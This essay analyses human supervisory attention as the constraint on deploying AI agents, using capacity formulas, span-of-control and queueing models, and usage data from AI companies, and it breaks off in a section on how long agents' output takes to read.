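# Human Attention as the Limit on AI Agent Autonomy

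## Supervisory attention and what makes a constraint binding

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. One person can run many agents at once, and together they can produce more work in a day than that person could read in a week. Some engineers, economists and company heads now hold that human attention is what limits the use of agents. They think the hours people can spend on supervision determine how much work they delegate and how much risk they accept, and that computing power and model ability matter less.

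In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou describes this from experience as a chief executive. On a busy day, Danjou runs between five and twenty agents. One drafts marketing copy, another prepares sales follow-ups, and others review a personnel policy or analyze a data export. Each finishes in a couple of minutes and then needs a decision. Danjou makes these decisions one at a time, and past a certain number of agents starts approving sales emails without reading them properly. The number stays at about six on a good day but reaches fifteen on a bad one, when Danjou is behind by noon.

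### What supervision consists of

No definition of an agent is generally accepted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines one broadly as any AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or sending messages to other agents. A narrower definition covers only systems that take several steps without anyone directing each one, which are the cases where supervision becomes a separate task.

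An agent's autonomy is how much it does before a person must approve, answer or check something. It is separate from the agent's capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on the design of such systems, treats autonomy as a decision that developers make. The same model with the same tools can work alone for hours or stop for permission before every action. Similarly, an agent with only a calculator that runs all day in the background, unwatched, has a great deal of autonomy but very little power.

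Supervisory attention is the human time that agents take up. Part of it goes into specifying the task, its limits and what would count as finished. Part goes into answering questions. Anthropic looked at half a million completed turns in Claude Code, its coding agent, and found that the agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clear up a vague request (13%), to get missing credentials or access (12%) and to ask for approval or confirmation (11%). Another part goes into watching the work in progress, so that the person can step in. When users interrupted Claude Code, 32% of the time they were supplying missing technical context or a correction, and 17% of the time the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude sorted the reasons, so the percentages are rough. The rest of the time goes into verification, which means checking that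 finished work is correct and does what the person wanted.

How the time divides depends a good deal on the task. Danjou can leave an agent on a long mechanical job for hours and give it almost no attention. Design work requires a decision every couple of minutes that only Danjou can make. A person can also move time from one part to another. A careful specification takes longer to write but saves questions later, which is why Danjou would rather an agent ask one sharp question before it starts than five vague ones afterwards.

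### Simon's argument about information

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in a 1971 essay on the design of organisations that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015) reprints long passages of the essay. Simon compared information to rabbits and attention to the lettuce they eat. Whether there are too many rabbits depends on how much lettuce there is, and when lettuce is scarce, some rabbits get it and others don't. Similarly, the more information there is, the scarcer attention becomes, and the more it matters how people divide it up.

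Simon therefore argued that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. He suggested that his friends calculate what the *New York Times* cost them, including the value of their reading time. The total usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel. The price of running an agent is similarly a poor guide to its full cost because it leaves out the time people spend supervising it.

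Simon also argued that a new computer or department relieves the rest of the organisation only if it absorbs more information than it produces, or, in his phrase, if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". An agent fails this test if it sends forty pages to a manager who could have settled the question in ten minutes, however good the pages are. Simon was writing about firms and offices in general, and writers on organisations have long used his argument. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, quote it near the start of a chapter on how control systems, communication, corporate governance and incentives steer attention inside firms.

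### When a scarce input is the binding one

An input is the binding constraint if adding more of it would raise output when adding more of the others would not. Most inputs are scarce, so scarcity alone does not make attention the binding constraint.

Suppose a firm pays for 100 agent-hours a week, an agent-hour being one hour of work by one agent, and each task takes an agent two hours. The agents can finish 50 tasks a week. If the firm's only supervisor can handle 23, supervisory attention is the binding constraint, because another 100 agent-hours would add nothing, while a second supervisor would bring the total to 46. If the supervisor could handle 71 tasks, agent-hours would be the binding constraint. A second supervisor would then have nothing to do, and the firm should buy more agent-hours instead.

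The value of an hour of attention is what one more hour of supervision would add in output or avoided loss. Economists call this a shadow price because it measures what the hour is worth to the firm, regardless of what the firm pays for it. When attention is the binding constraint, this value can be several times the supervisor's wage. If something else is binding, an extra hour adds no output, although the supervisor can still use it to look for mistakes.

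Idle agents are weaker evidence that attention is a binding constraint than they seem. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, call human attention the bottleneck for agent output at their company. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, accepts this but notes that they never discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. If the output that agents would produce in their idle time is worth little, then the extra human attention needed to produce it is worth little too.

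### A rule for supervisory capacity

A simple formula gives the number of tasks a supervisor can get through in a week:

N = H / (s + q + v·r)

Here H is the hours of attention available, s, q and r are the hours an average task needs for specifying, answering and reviewing, and v is the fraction of finished tasks that the supervisor reviews. Every task takes s + q hours, and a fraction v of tasks take a further r hours, so the average time per task is s + q + vr. Dividing H by this average gives N.

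Suppose a supervisor has 25 hours a week for agents and spends 15 minutes specifying a task (s = 0.25), six minutes answering questions about it (q = 0.1) and 45 minutes on a review (r = 0.75). These figures are illustrative.

| Review share | Attention per task | Tasks per week | Checked | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (v = 1) | 1.10 hours | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| One-fifth (v = 0.2) | 0.50 hours | 50 | 10 | 40 |
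| None (v = 0) | 0.35 hours | 71 | 0 | 71 |

Reviewing one-fifth of tasks instead of all of them roughly doubles output. Checking time falls from about 17 hours to 7.5, because the supervisor needs the rest to specify and answer for the additional tasks, and forty tasks a week go out unread. Giving up review altogether still leaves a limit on output, since someone has to say what the agents should do.

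The formula does not include the agents' speed, so faster agents change none of these figures. In the firm with 100 agent-hours, doubling the agents' speed raises what they could finish from 50 tasks to 100, but a supervisor who reviews everything still gets through 23. Danjou makes the same point from experience, noting that agents that run twice as fast come back to the supervisor twice as often. Speed matters only once the supervisor has stopped reviewing. Attention then allows 71 tasks but the agents can finish only 50, so faster agents would raise output until it reached 71.

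Better agents do increase the number of tasks a supervisor can manage, because their quality affects s, q and r. For a supervisor who checks everything, nearly all the gain comes from making work easier to check. Halving review time would raise the number of tasks from 23 to about 34, while halving the time spent on questions would raise it only to 24.

The rule also gives the value of an hour of attention. When attention is the binding constraint, one more hour allows 0.9 of a task under full review, two tasks at one-fifth review and nearly three with no review. If a sound task is worth $200 after the agent's running costs, the hour is worth about $180 under full review and $400 at one-fifth review, minus the expected losses from errors in the additional unchecked tasks. The supervisor at one-fifth review could instead spend the hour checking one or two of the forty tasks that would have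 gone out unread, and the hour's value would then be the loss avoided. By analogy with Simon's test, delegating a task that needs 1.1 hours of attention saves time only if the person would have taken longer than that to do it.

The formula assumes that tasks are alike, that questions arrive when the supervisor is free, and that switching between tasks takes no time or effort. It also has no separate term for time spent watching, so those hours must be subtracted from H before dividing. The 23, 50 and 71 are best read as upper limits that real supervisors will probably not reach.

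### The range of supervision

Supervision runs from approving every action to approving nothing, and each arrangement changes a different term in the formula.

At the strict end, the agent asks for approval before each action, as Claude Code does by default. If a task involves thirty actions and each approval takes a minute, approvals add half an hour to q, and a supervisor who also reviews every result gets through about 16 tasks a week. Auto-approval, a setting that lets an agent act without asking for approval each time, removes that half-hour. The supervisor can still approve every result, which is the 23-task case, or review only a sample, which is the 50-task case.

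Further along, people handle only exceptions. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that worked roughly this way. Over five months, three engineers, later seven, built an internal product with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and wrote none of the code by hand. They merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). People could review these but did not have to. Agents reviewed one another's work and brought in a person only when something called for judgment. In OpenAI's plainest statement of the attention view, Ryan Lopopolo, an engineer there, explains that the team worked this way to make the most of "our one truly scarce resource: human time and attention".

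The team averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, or about 17 a week, which the supervisor in the example could have reviewed in full. The engineers presumably spent their hours on other work, and Lopopolo reports that their main job was building the tests, tools and written rules that let the agents work reliably. In the formula, that work is overhead that reduces H, rather than part of any task. The team was also building a test version for colleagues and a few outside testers, so its mistakes were easy to fix, and Lopopolo warns against assuming the method will work on other projects without similar investment.

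Unsupervised operation is at the far end, where agents' work takes effect without anyone having checked the actions or the result. If the agents also ask no questions, only s remains and the ceiling rises to 100 tasks. Unsupervised operation is more common than the name suggests. The forty unread tasks in the sampling case are unsupervised, even though their supervisor spends all week reviewing others.

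Other schemes divide the range differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* names five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help, a consultant gives feedback on work that the agent plans and carries out, and an observer is the least involved in the work. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a ladder for programmers. On one step, a second agent can take over the approvals, and on the next step up, the person relies on evidence that the agent supplies, such as passing tests and screenshots. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, which does not require approving every action. That is reasonable, but a person has to watch the agent to be in that position, and watching uses some of the same 25 hours.

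### Who thinks that attention binds

Lopopolo's team and Wilmers and colleagues reached the attention view from inside AI companies. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends it to the whole economy and treats "human verification bandwidth" as the limit on growth.

Others would look first at what agents can do. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), coding agents still perform unevenly in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). Supervisors also spend attention on failed work. If 46% of the work were sound, a supervisor who reviewed 23 tasks a week would find ten or eleven worth keeping. Capability may therefore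 be the underlying limit even where people experience it as a shortage of time.

There is some evidence against that reading. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before stopping, and found that the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. If ability alone set the length, each new model should have produced a jump, but the growth was smooth. The company concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The measure is loose, though, because a better model may finish the same job sooner, and users may have been setting bigger jobs.

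The cost of agents may also be the binding constraint. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers run up agent bills of $23,000 a day, and at that price a firm may well run out of budget before it runs out of supervisors. Danjou's case for running a swarm rests on agents costing cents while attention takes a day, which does not hold everywhere.

The remaining view is that the limit is how slowly firms reorganise. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. This view overlaps with the attention view, because a firm that gives ten more people the authority to approve agents' work has both reorganised and raised H. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) does not name a single limit and describes AI research as having "many potential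 bottlenecks". To tell the possible limits apart, a firm would have to change one input while holding the others fixed, for example by adding supervisors without buying more agent-hours, and see whether it finished more work.

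## How many agents one person can supervise

The formula for a supervisor's weekly tasks assumes that the supervisor is free whenever an agent needs something. That is often untrue when several agents run at once, because two may need an answer in the same minute and one has to wait. The number of agents a person can supervise at once, called the span, therefore needs its own calculation. Robotics researchers worked one out about twenty years before coding agents came into common use.

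### The span formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, wanted to measure how far a robot stretches its operator's attention. They started from neglect time, which is how long a robot can work usefully after the operator turns to something else. A robot left alone eventually hits an obstacle or drifts off course, and its neglect time ends when its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. The robot takes up a fraction of the operator's time equal to interaction time divided by the sum of the two, and the span is the inverse of that fraction:

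span = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

An agent that works for 30 minutes and then needs six minutes of attention takes up a sixth of its supervisor's time, so one person can supervise six such agents. The supervisor attends to each agent in turn, without a break, while the other five work.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used neglect time, the time one robot can be left alone, to work out how an operator could run others in the meantime. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, reversed the calculation by measuring how many robots people could keep active and for how long, then calculating the interaction effort. This is useful because most interaction consists of thinking, which an observer can't time directly.

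A supervisor with a larger span does not necessarily get more work done. Each cycle consists of a stretch of agent work and the interaction that follows it. A supervisor who spends six minutes on each interaction can complete at most ten cycles an hour, however long the agents run in between. If faster agents do the same work in 15 minutes instead of 30, the span falls from 6 to 3.5, but the maximum is still ten cycles an hour. Olsen and Goodrich note that an engineer could lengthen a robot's neglect time just by slowing the robot down, which would be pointless for most jobs. They also warn that autonomy can increase interaction time. A robot that took its instructions in formal logic might run unattended for a long time, but writing the instructions could take the operator more time than the robot saved.

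Neglect time also depends on the supervisor, since someone who distrusts an agent will check on it early. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits neglect time into how long a robot can manage by itself and how long the person thinks it can. In the study, the two most common span formulas both overestimated how many robots a person could supervise. The more people misjudged the robots' abilities, the further the actual span fell below what those abilities would have allowed.

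The formula also omits the time a robot spends waiting for its operator. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added it:

span = 1 + neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time)

Cummings and Mitchell studied twelve people, mostly officer cadets and serving officers, who each supervised four simulated uncrewed aircraft on a mission against air defences. An aircraft could wait because the operator was busy with another one, or because the operator hadn't noticed that it needed anything. The first kind of wait averaged 35 seconds and the second averaged 264 seconds. For instance, some operators forgot to fire on a target and left an aircraft circling. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits, the predicted number of aircraft one person could supervise fell by between 36% and 67%.

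The 36% came from the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Even in that version, operators overlooked aircraft that needed a new plan. In another version, the software pointed out busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes, and operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. A dashboard full of suggestions could plausibly have the same effect on someone supervising software agents.

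### Why added agents mostly wait

Even a supervisor who immediately notices when an agent stops will keep some agents waiting, because agents don't stop at evenly spaced times. *Finite-Source Queueing Systems and their Applications* (Sztrik, 2001) gives the span formula as the saturation number, which is the largest number of machines that can share one server without making each other wait. The formula holds only if all stretches of work are the same length and all services are the same length.

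Factories have long had this problem with machines that break down and share one repairer. *Machine-repairmen problem*, a chapter on production systems, solves it for times that vary at random. Suppose an agent's working time still averages 30 minutes and its interaction time six, but both follow an exponential distribution, in which most times are shorter than the average and a few are much longer. Let p(k) be the share of the day during which exactly k agents are working. Agents stop at a rate of k every 30 minutes, and the supervisor restarts one every six minutes. Over a long day, the number of working agents must rise from k − 1 to k as often as it falls back, so

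p(k − 1) / 6 = p(k) · k / 30, which gives p(k) = p(k − 1) · 5 / k

With six agents, and a weight of 1 for the state in which none is working, the weights for zero to six working agents are 1, 5, 12.5, 20.8, 26.0, 26.0 and 21.7, which add up to 113.1. The supervisor has nothing to do only when all six are working, which is 21.7/113.1 or 19.2% of the time. The supervisor is therefore busy 80.8% of the time and completes 8.1 cycles an hour instead of ten. At that rate, each of the six agents completes a cycle about every 44.5 minutes. Work and interaction take 36 of those minutes, and the agent waits for the other 8.5.

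The same calculation for other numbers of agents gives:

| Agents | Supervisor busy | Cycles per hour | Wait per cycle | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 4.7 | 2.3 min | 0.2 |
| 4 | 60% | 6.0 | 3.9 min | 0.4 |
| 6 | 81% | 8.1 | 8.5 min | 1.2 |
| 8 | 93% | 9.3 | 16 min | 2.4 |
| 12 | 99.7% | 10.0 | 36 min | 6.0 |

Doubling the number of agents from six to twelve adds fewer than two cycles an hour and quadruples the wait. The supervisor can restart at most ten agents an hour, and each works for half an hour after a restart, so on average no more than five can be working at once, however many there are. At a typical moment, four agents are working in a group of six, compared with five in a group of twelve. About one of the six added agents is working, and nearly all the rest are in the queue.

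The cause of the waiting changes as agents are added. Six agents would never wait if all times were fixed, so their 8.5 minutes of waiting come entirely from random variation in those times. Sometimes all six are working and the supervisor is idle, but the supervisor can't use that time later when three agents stop at once. Twelve agents would wait 36 minutes each even with fixed times, because there are too many for one supervisor.

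With six agents, the wait is 8.5 minutes, for which Cummings and Mitchell's formula gives a span of 3.1, so six is too many. With four agents, the wait is 3.9 minutes and the formula gives 4.0. The corrected span is therefore about four, a third below the original six, even if the supervisor overlooks nothing. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed markedly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, a fifth agent would keep the supervisor busy 72% of the time.

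A supervisor may still reasonably run more than four agents if waiting does little harm. Eight agents complete 50% more cycles than four, but they have to queue for attention and keep the supervisor busy 93% of the time. A 15-minute wait hardly matters for an agent drafting marketing copy, while for aircraft, waiting can mean losing the mission. The best number depends on the consequences of waiting and on how well the supervisor copes with the workload.

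### Long interactions and shared queues

How the working times vary around their average makes no difference to these results, as *Machine-repairmen problem* shows, but the spread of interaction times does matter. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, give a standard formula for the average wait when tasks arrive at random and compete for one team's attention:

wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + V) / 2 × m

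Here ρ is the fraction of the time the team is busy, m is the average attention a task needs, and V measures how much that attention varies (the variance divided by the square of the average). If a supervisor is busy 80% of the time and every task takes exactly six minutes, V is zero and the average wait is 12 minutes. If, at the same workload, nine tasks in ten take two minutes and the tenth takes 42, the average task still takes six minutes, but V is 4 and the average wait is an hour. The model assumes that tasks arrive at the same rate however many are already waiting, but an agent that is waiting can't send another request, so these waits are longer than those in the table.

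Work done with AI may well have this uneven pattern. Most drafts need only a quick look, but an error the reviewer misses can take a long time to repair later. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can therefore reduce the average human time per task and still make the queue longer. Suppose tasks done by hand take exactly ten minutes each and keep the team busy 60% of the time, so that the average wait is 7.5 minutes. If AI cuts the average task to eight minutes but raises V to 4, the wait rises to about 18 minutes. Supervisors who want shorter waits should therefore track their longest interactions as well as the average. Handling the 42-minute cases in a separate part of the day would probably help the other agents more than cutting a few seconds from each two-minute answer.

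Supervisors can also share a queue. If two people with six agents each instead share all twelve, with whoever is free answering the next request, their combined output rises from 16.2 to 17.2 cycles an hour and the wait falls from 8.5 minutes to 5.9. The gain grows with the size of the pool. In the chapter's own example, sixty machines with ten repairers make 35.3 parts a day when each repairer looks after six machines, and 39.7 when all ten look after all sixty. Sharing works well for machines that are alike, but two supervisors of software agents could share a queue only if each understood the other's tasks well enough to answer questions about them, and learning them that well takes time.

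### The cost of switching between agents

A supervisor who turns to a different agent has to recall what it was asked to do and find out what has happened since. Olsen and Goodrich divided an interaction into four steps: choosing which robot to help, taking in its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. They expected the first two steps to take longer as the number of robots grew. They thought taking in the situation was probably the largest single limit on how many robots one person could supervise, however capable the robots became.

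Short switching delays have a large effect when the supervisor is already busy. If returning to an agent adds two minutes to each six-minute interaction, the simple formula gives a span of 4.75 agents instead of 6. In the queueing model, six agents together then complete 6.8 cycles an hour instead of 8.1, and each waits about 15 minutes per cycle for the supervisor instead of 8.5.

Adding agents can reduce output if each interaction takes longer as their number grows. Suppose an interaction takes six minutes with one agent and half a minute longer for each further agent. With six agents, each interaction takes 8.5 minutes, and the agents complete about 6.5 cycles an hour. With twelve, each takes 11.5 minutes, which limits the supervisor to about 5.2 cycles an hour. The half-minute is invented, but any steady increase would eventually reduce output as more agents are added.

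Nobody seems to have a good measurement of how many minutes a person loses when switching between agents. Cummings and Mitchell tried to isolate this switching time but could not separate it from interaction time, because their software recorded when an operator selected an aircraft but not when the operator had understood the aircraft's problem.

The best evidence on coding agents comes from *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study of 16 developers at the company. In a survey before the experiment, 14 said that switching between agent sessions was mentally taxing, 15 reported trouble reconstructing the decisions their agents had made, and 11 reported missing changes in an agent's status. In earlier interviews with another group, one developer said that after focusing on the details in a second window, they could not remember, or even find, the instructions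 they had given in the first.

Each of the 16 developers then had up to 20 minutes to do six small programming tasks with their usual kind of coding assistant, and up to 20 minutes to do six others with a tool built to make supervision easier. The tool planned which tasks could safely run side by side, kept a summary of each session, and showed which agents had finished or needed an answer. With the tool, developers completed an average of 5.7 of the six tasks, up from 4.2, and finished 63% more tasks per minute. They also ran about one more agent at their busiest moment. They agreed less that switching sessions disrupted their focus (2.7 on a seven-point scale, down from 4.5). Their rating for noticing when an agent finished or needed them rose from 3.6 to 6.2, which suggests that the tool also reduced the kind of wait that caused the most harm in the aircraft experiment.

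The whole gain can't be attributed to easier switching, because the tool also planned the work, and some developers might have managed nearly as well with the plan alone. The study also left out much of what supervisors do, since participants did not have to review or merge code. Their sense of control over the agents barely changed. Long and colleagues conclude that making parallel work easier to follow does not by itself make it easier to verify. In a real project, a person would still have to judge the extra agents' work.

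Agents also perform worse when they switch between tasks. *Switch-SWE* (2026) measured how coding agents fare when they have to leave a programming task unfinished, work on something else and come back. Every agent tested solved fewer tasks after switching, by between 6 and 15 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 solved the most without interruption, at 53.5%, but GLM-5.3 solved the most with switching, at 43%. An agent that supervised several others in a person's place would probably suffer similar losses, although the study did not test supervision.

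Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, recommends reviewing several agents' results together to reduce switching. Osmani compares returning to an agent after a break to reloading a program from cold, and thinks most people can properly review the work of only a low single-digit number of agents. Batching makes the first agent to finish wait for the last. It suits work in which agents run for a long time and need a person only at the end. An agent that stops halfway to ask a question loses more by waiting, so it is important to decide when it should ask.

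### When an agent should ask

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that each lack a piece of information and share one person they can ask. The running example is a manager whose agents each handle a purchase. One agent doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time. It could search the records of earlier orders, which takes effort and may turn up nothing, or ask the manager. Meanwhile, it may have other work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as adding up each supplier's costs.

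The model divides time into periods. In each period, an agent can either search once or do one unit of other work. It can send a question at any time and carry on while it waits, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer itself. The person is available in each period with probability a and, if available, can answer one question. Each period that a task remains unfinished costs w. A search costs c, sending a question costs κ (the interruption), and answering it costs η (the person's time). The aim is to minimise the total cost.

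Each failed search makes it less likely that the information is in the records. If the chance that it is there is p, and a search finds it with probability α when it is, then after k failures the next search succeeds with probability

q(k) = p·α·(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p·(1 − α)^k)

Take an agent that has finished its other work and sent its question, and finds the person unavailable. It should keep searching as long as

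q(k)(η + w/a) > c

The right-hand side is the penalty for one more search. The left-hand side is the chance that the search succeeds, multiplied by what success saves. A successful search spares the person the penalty of answering, η, and spares the task an expected wait of 1/a periods, with a penalty of w per period. When the person's time is scarcer, a is smaller and the agent should keep searching for longer.

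Wang and colleagues give an example with w = η = 1, c = 0.1, a = 0.5, p = 0.6 and α = 0.5. A success then saves 3, so searching is worthwhile while the chance of success is above about 3.3%. That chance starts at 30% and falls to 4.3% after four failures and 2.2% after five, when the agent should stop and wait. How long it should search before sending the question depends on κ, the penalty for interrupting. It should ask at once if κ is 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches if κ is 8.

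### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

An agent often has more reason to ask a person a question when it has plenty of other work, because it can keep working while the person answers. If the agent searched for the answer itself, it would use time it could have spent on that work.

Suppose a single search settles whether the information is in the records, and the chance that it is there is 50%. Let w, κ and η all equal 1, with c = 0.1 and a = 0.5. If the agent has no other work, it should search first, because the average cost is 3.10, compared with 3.30 for asking first. If it has one unit of other work left, it should ask first, because the average cost is 3.55, compared with 3.60 for searching first. The person then has to answer in 75% of cases instead of 50%. The cost difference is small, and in this example the extra work changes the agent's choice only when the chance of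 finding the information is between 42% and 52.5%. But the general tendency also appeared in tests with repeated searches, where Wang and colleagues found that an extra unit of work raised the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings they tried.

Firms that judge agents by how rarely they ask questions could therefore choose the wrong ones. An agent that asks early and works on something else while it waits may interrupt more often but still finish its tasks at a lower total cost.

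### The price two tasks impose on each other

An answer to one agent delays the others. The size of the delay is simplest to see when two agents are blocked, meaning that they have no other work and nothing left to find in the records. Each needs the person, and one has to go second. The second waits an extra 1/a periods on average, and the person should leave the less urgent task until last, so sharing one person costs the pair

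min(w_i, w_j) / a

If two tasks lose 4 and 1 units of value per period of delay and the person is available half the time, handling the more urgent task first makes the other wait 1/0.5 = 2 more periods, for a loss of 2 units.

For blocked tasks like these, the total cost of sharing the supervisor is the sum of the costs for every pair of tasks, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tasks. When a is 0.5, six blocked tasks that each cost 1 per period form 15 pairs with a total sharing cost of 30, and twelve such tasks form 66 pairs with a total of 132. Doubling the number of agents more than quadruples the cost of sharing, much as it quadrupled the wait in the repairer model.

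When agents can still search the records for answers, the person can't rank their questions by looking at each task separately. Wang and colleagues show this with three tasks and a person who is always available. Task A is urgent, with a penalty of 4 for each period it stays unresolved, and there is a 75% chance that its answer is in the records. Task B has a penalty of 1 per period and a 10% chance. Task C has a penalty of 0.5 per period, and only the person can resolve it. If A and B are the only tasks, the person should answer A first, which gives an expected total penalty of 6.10, compared with 6.14 for starting with B. If C is added, the person should start with B, which gives 7.36, compared with 7.65 for starting with A. While the person answers B, A's agent will probably find the answer in the records, which leaves the person free for C.

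A and B are the same in both cases, but A should come first in the first case and B in the second. No score based only on each task's own details can therefore always be right. This is a problem for software that sorts agents' questions by urgency, although in this example the wrong order is only 4% worse.

### How much better coordination saves

Finding the best plan exactly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It calculates the penalty each task would incur with a person to itself, adds the extra penalty for each pair of tasks sharing a person, and chooses the next step that keeps the estimated total lowest. They tested it on 864 synthetic cases of three or four tasks each, for which they could also calculate the best plan.

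On average, the policy's cost was within 0.07% of the optimum. It was 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task first, 29% lower than having each agent search once and then ask, and 31% lower than asking in random order. Most of this saving comes from having each agent decide sensibly whether to search or ask, since a simpler policy that did this but ignored the other agents came within about 1% of the full policy in these small cases. Accounting for the queue mattered more as the number of tasks rose, and saved 12% with 48 tasks.

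Wang and colleagues then had language-model agents carry out purchasing tasks, with four agents sharing one person in each run. The agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, had to choose the cheapest supplier that met an unstated delivery deadline. Some of the documents they searched were decoys, such as outdated drafts and requirements for other purchases. The agents chose the right supplier all 640 times. The new policy had the lowest average cost in every setting, though in one it tied with two other policies. When the person was available only a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, its average cost was 11% lower than that of the policy that ignored other agents. Results varied widely over the ten runs in that setting, but the paper's mathematical model predicts a similar saving of 9%. When the person was always available and searches were expensive, taking account of the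 queue saved nothing.

The "person" in these runs was a script that returned the right answer, so the study tested how agents coordinate and did not observe anyone's attention. The savings are also in total cost, most of which is delay, and they give little indication of how many hours a supervisor would get back. For the supervisor in the earlier example who checks every result, questions take six of the 66 minutes each task needs, and timing them better does not reduce the review time.

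The model assumes that the chances of finding information and of reaching the person are known. Wrong estimates usually did little harm, raising the average gap from the optimum to at most 0.74%, but the gap reached 10% in the worst case. People tend to check in for a while and answer several questions in a row, but the model assumes they come and go at random and answer one question per period.

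A more serious simplification is that agents never act on a guess and every answer is correct, whether it comes from the person or a search. This assumes that the person answers the fifteenth question in the queue as carefully as the first, but Danjou's half-read sales emails suggest that real supervisors don't.

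## Where supervisors' hours go in firms that use agents

Calculating a real supervisor's span requires knowing how long agents work, how long they wait and what their supervisors do in the meantime. AI companies have the best data on this, because they keep detailed logs and their staff use agents heavily. The fullest account is an October 2026 study of Anthropic's own workforce by Wilmers and colleagues. OpenAI researchers have compared how the company's staff and customers use Codex.

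### Six agent-hours to one employee hour

According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a summary on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), Wilmers and colleagues drew on employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars, interviewers' scorecards for job candidates and 17 long interviews with employees. They compared the hours worked by agents and employees. Some agents were interactive, meaning an employee directed them in a session, and others ran autonomously. In March 2026, the two kinds together worked more hours than employees for the first time. By August, the interactive agents alone worked six hours for every employee hour.

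This ratio can be higher than the number of agents a typical person supervises at once, because agents can work at night and at weekends, and a few heavy users can account for much of the total. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports very uneven use at OpenAI. On 11 June 2026, the median employee's Codex agents ran for 2.5 hours, less than a third of an eight-hour day. At the 99th percentile, they ran for about 71 hours, or roughly three agents running around the clock. Most people at Anthropic may likewise have ratios well below six to one.

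### What the agents wait for

In Anthropic's interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person to give an instruction, confirm a result or choose the next step. One employee described the experience as *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, which is the title of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

The 80% figure could come from quite different situations, so it is not strong evidence of a shortage of attention. In the queueing example with 30 minutes of work and six of interaction, one supervisor can keep at most five agents working, so agents would be stopped 80% of the time if the supervisor had 25 of them. A single agent could also be stopped 80% of the time, with no queue, if it works for two minutes and its user takes eight to read the result and reply. The user may also be away. An agent that starts at five in the afternoon, finishes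 at six and waits until nine the next morning is stopped for 15 of those 16 hours.

More supervisors would help only in the first case. In the second, the firm would do better to make results quicker to read. In the third, an agent that finished its work overnight has probably delayed nobody.

The meaning of the six-to-one ratio also depends on whether the six agent hours include waiting. Suppose agents are active for a fifth of the time. If the six hours are all active work, there are 30 hours of open sessions for each employee hour. If they include waiting, agents do only 1.2 hours of active work per employee hour.

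An idle agent also costs almost nothing, because it generates no text while it waits for an answer. A factory machine that sits idle for 80% of the day ties up the money spent to buy it, but an idle agent only delays its task. This is why Hochstein's question about whether busy agents matter to the business is hard to dismiss.

Anthropic's employees don't seem to treat waiting agents as their most urgent problem. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Some of that comes from the company's growth, but the increase is 16% even among technical staff who manage nobody. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that engineers now do more strategic work, which people have to talk through. If so, an hour of discussion is worth more to them than an hour of restarting agents. Or people may find it harder to keep a colleague waiting than an agent.

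Supervisors spend some of their attention deciding which agent to answer. One engineer in the study compared the agents to children, who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this to older research on automation, which held that software needs some model of what people are doing to judge when to interrupt them. Anthropic's employees have responded by building an agent that sorts the other agents' requests. Wang and colleagues cite this kind of tool as an example of the problem they study.

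### How long a week's output would take to read

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote. They converted tokens, the small units of text that a model produces, into words at 0.75 words per token, and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. At that rate a person reads 20,000 tokens an hour:

250 × 60 / 0.75 = 20,000

The reading times below are the ones that Hochstein takes from the study, and the token counts follow from them.

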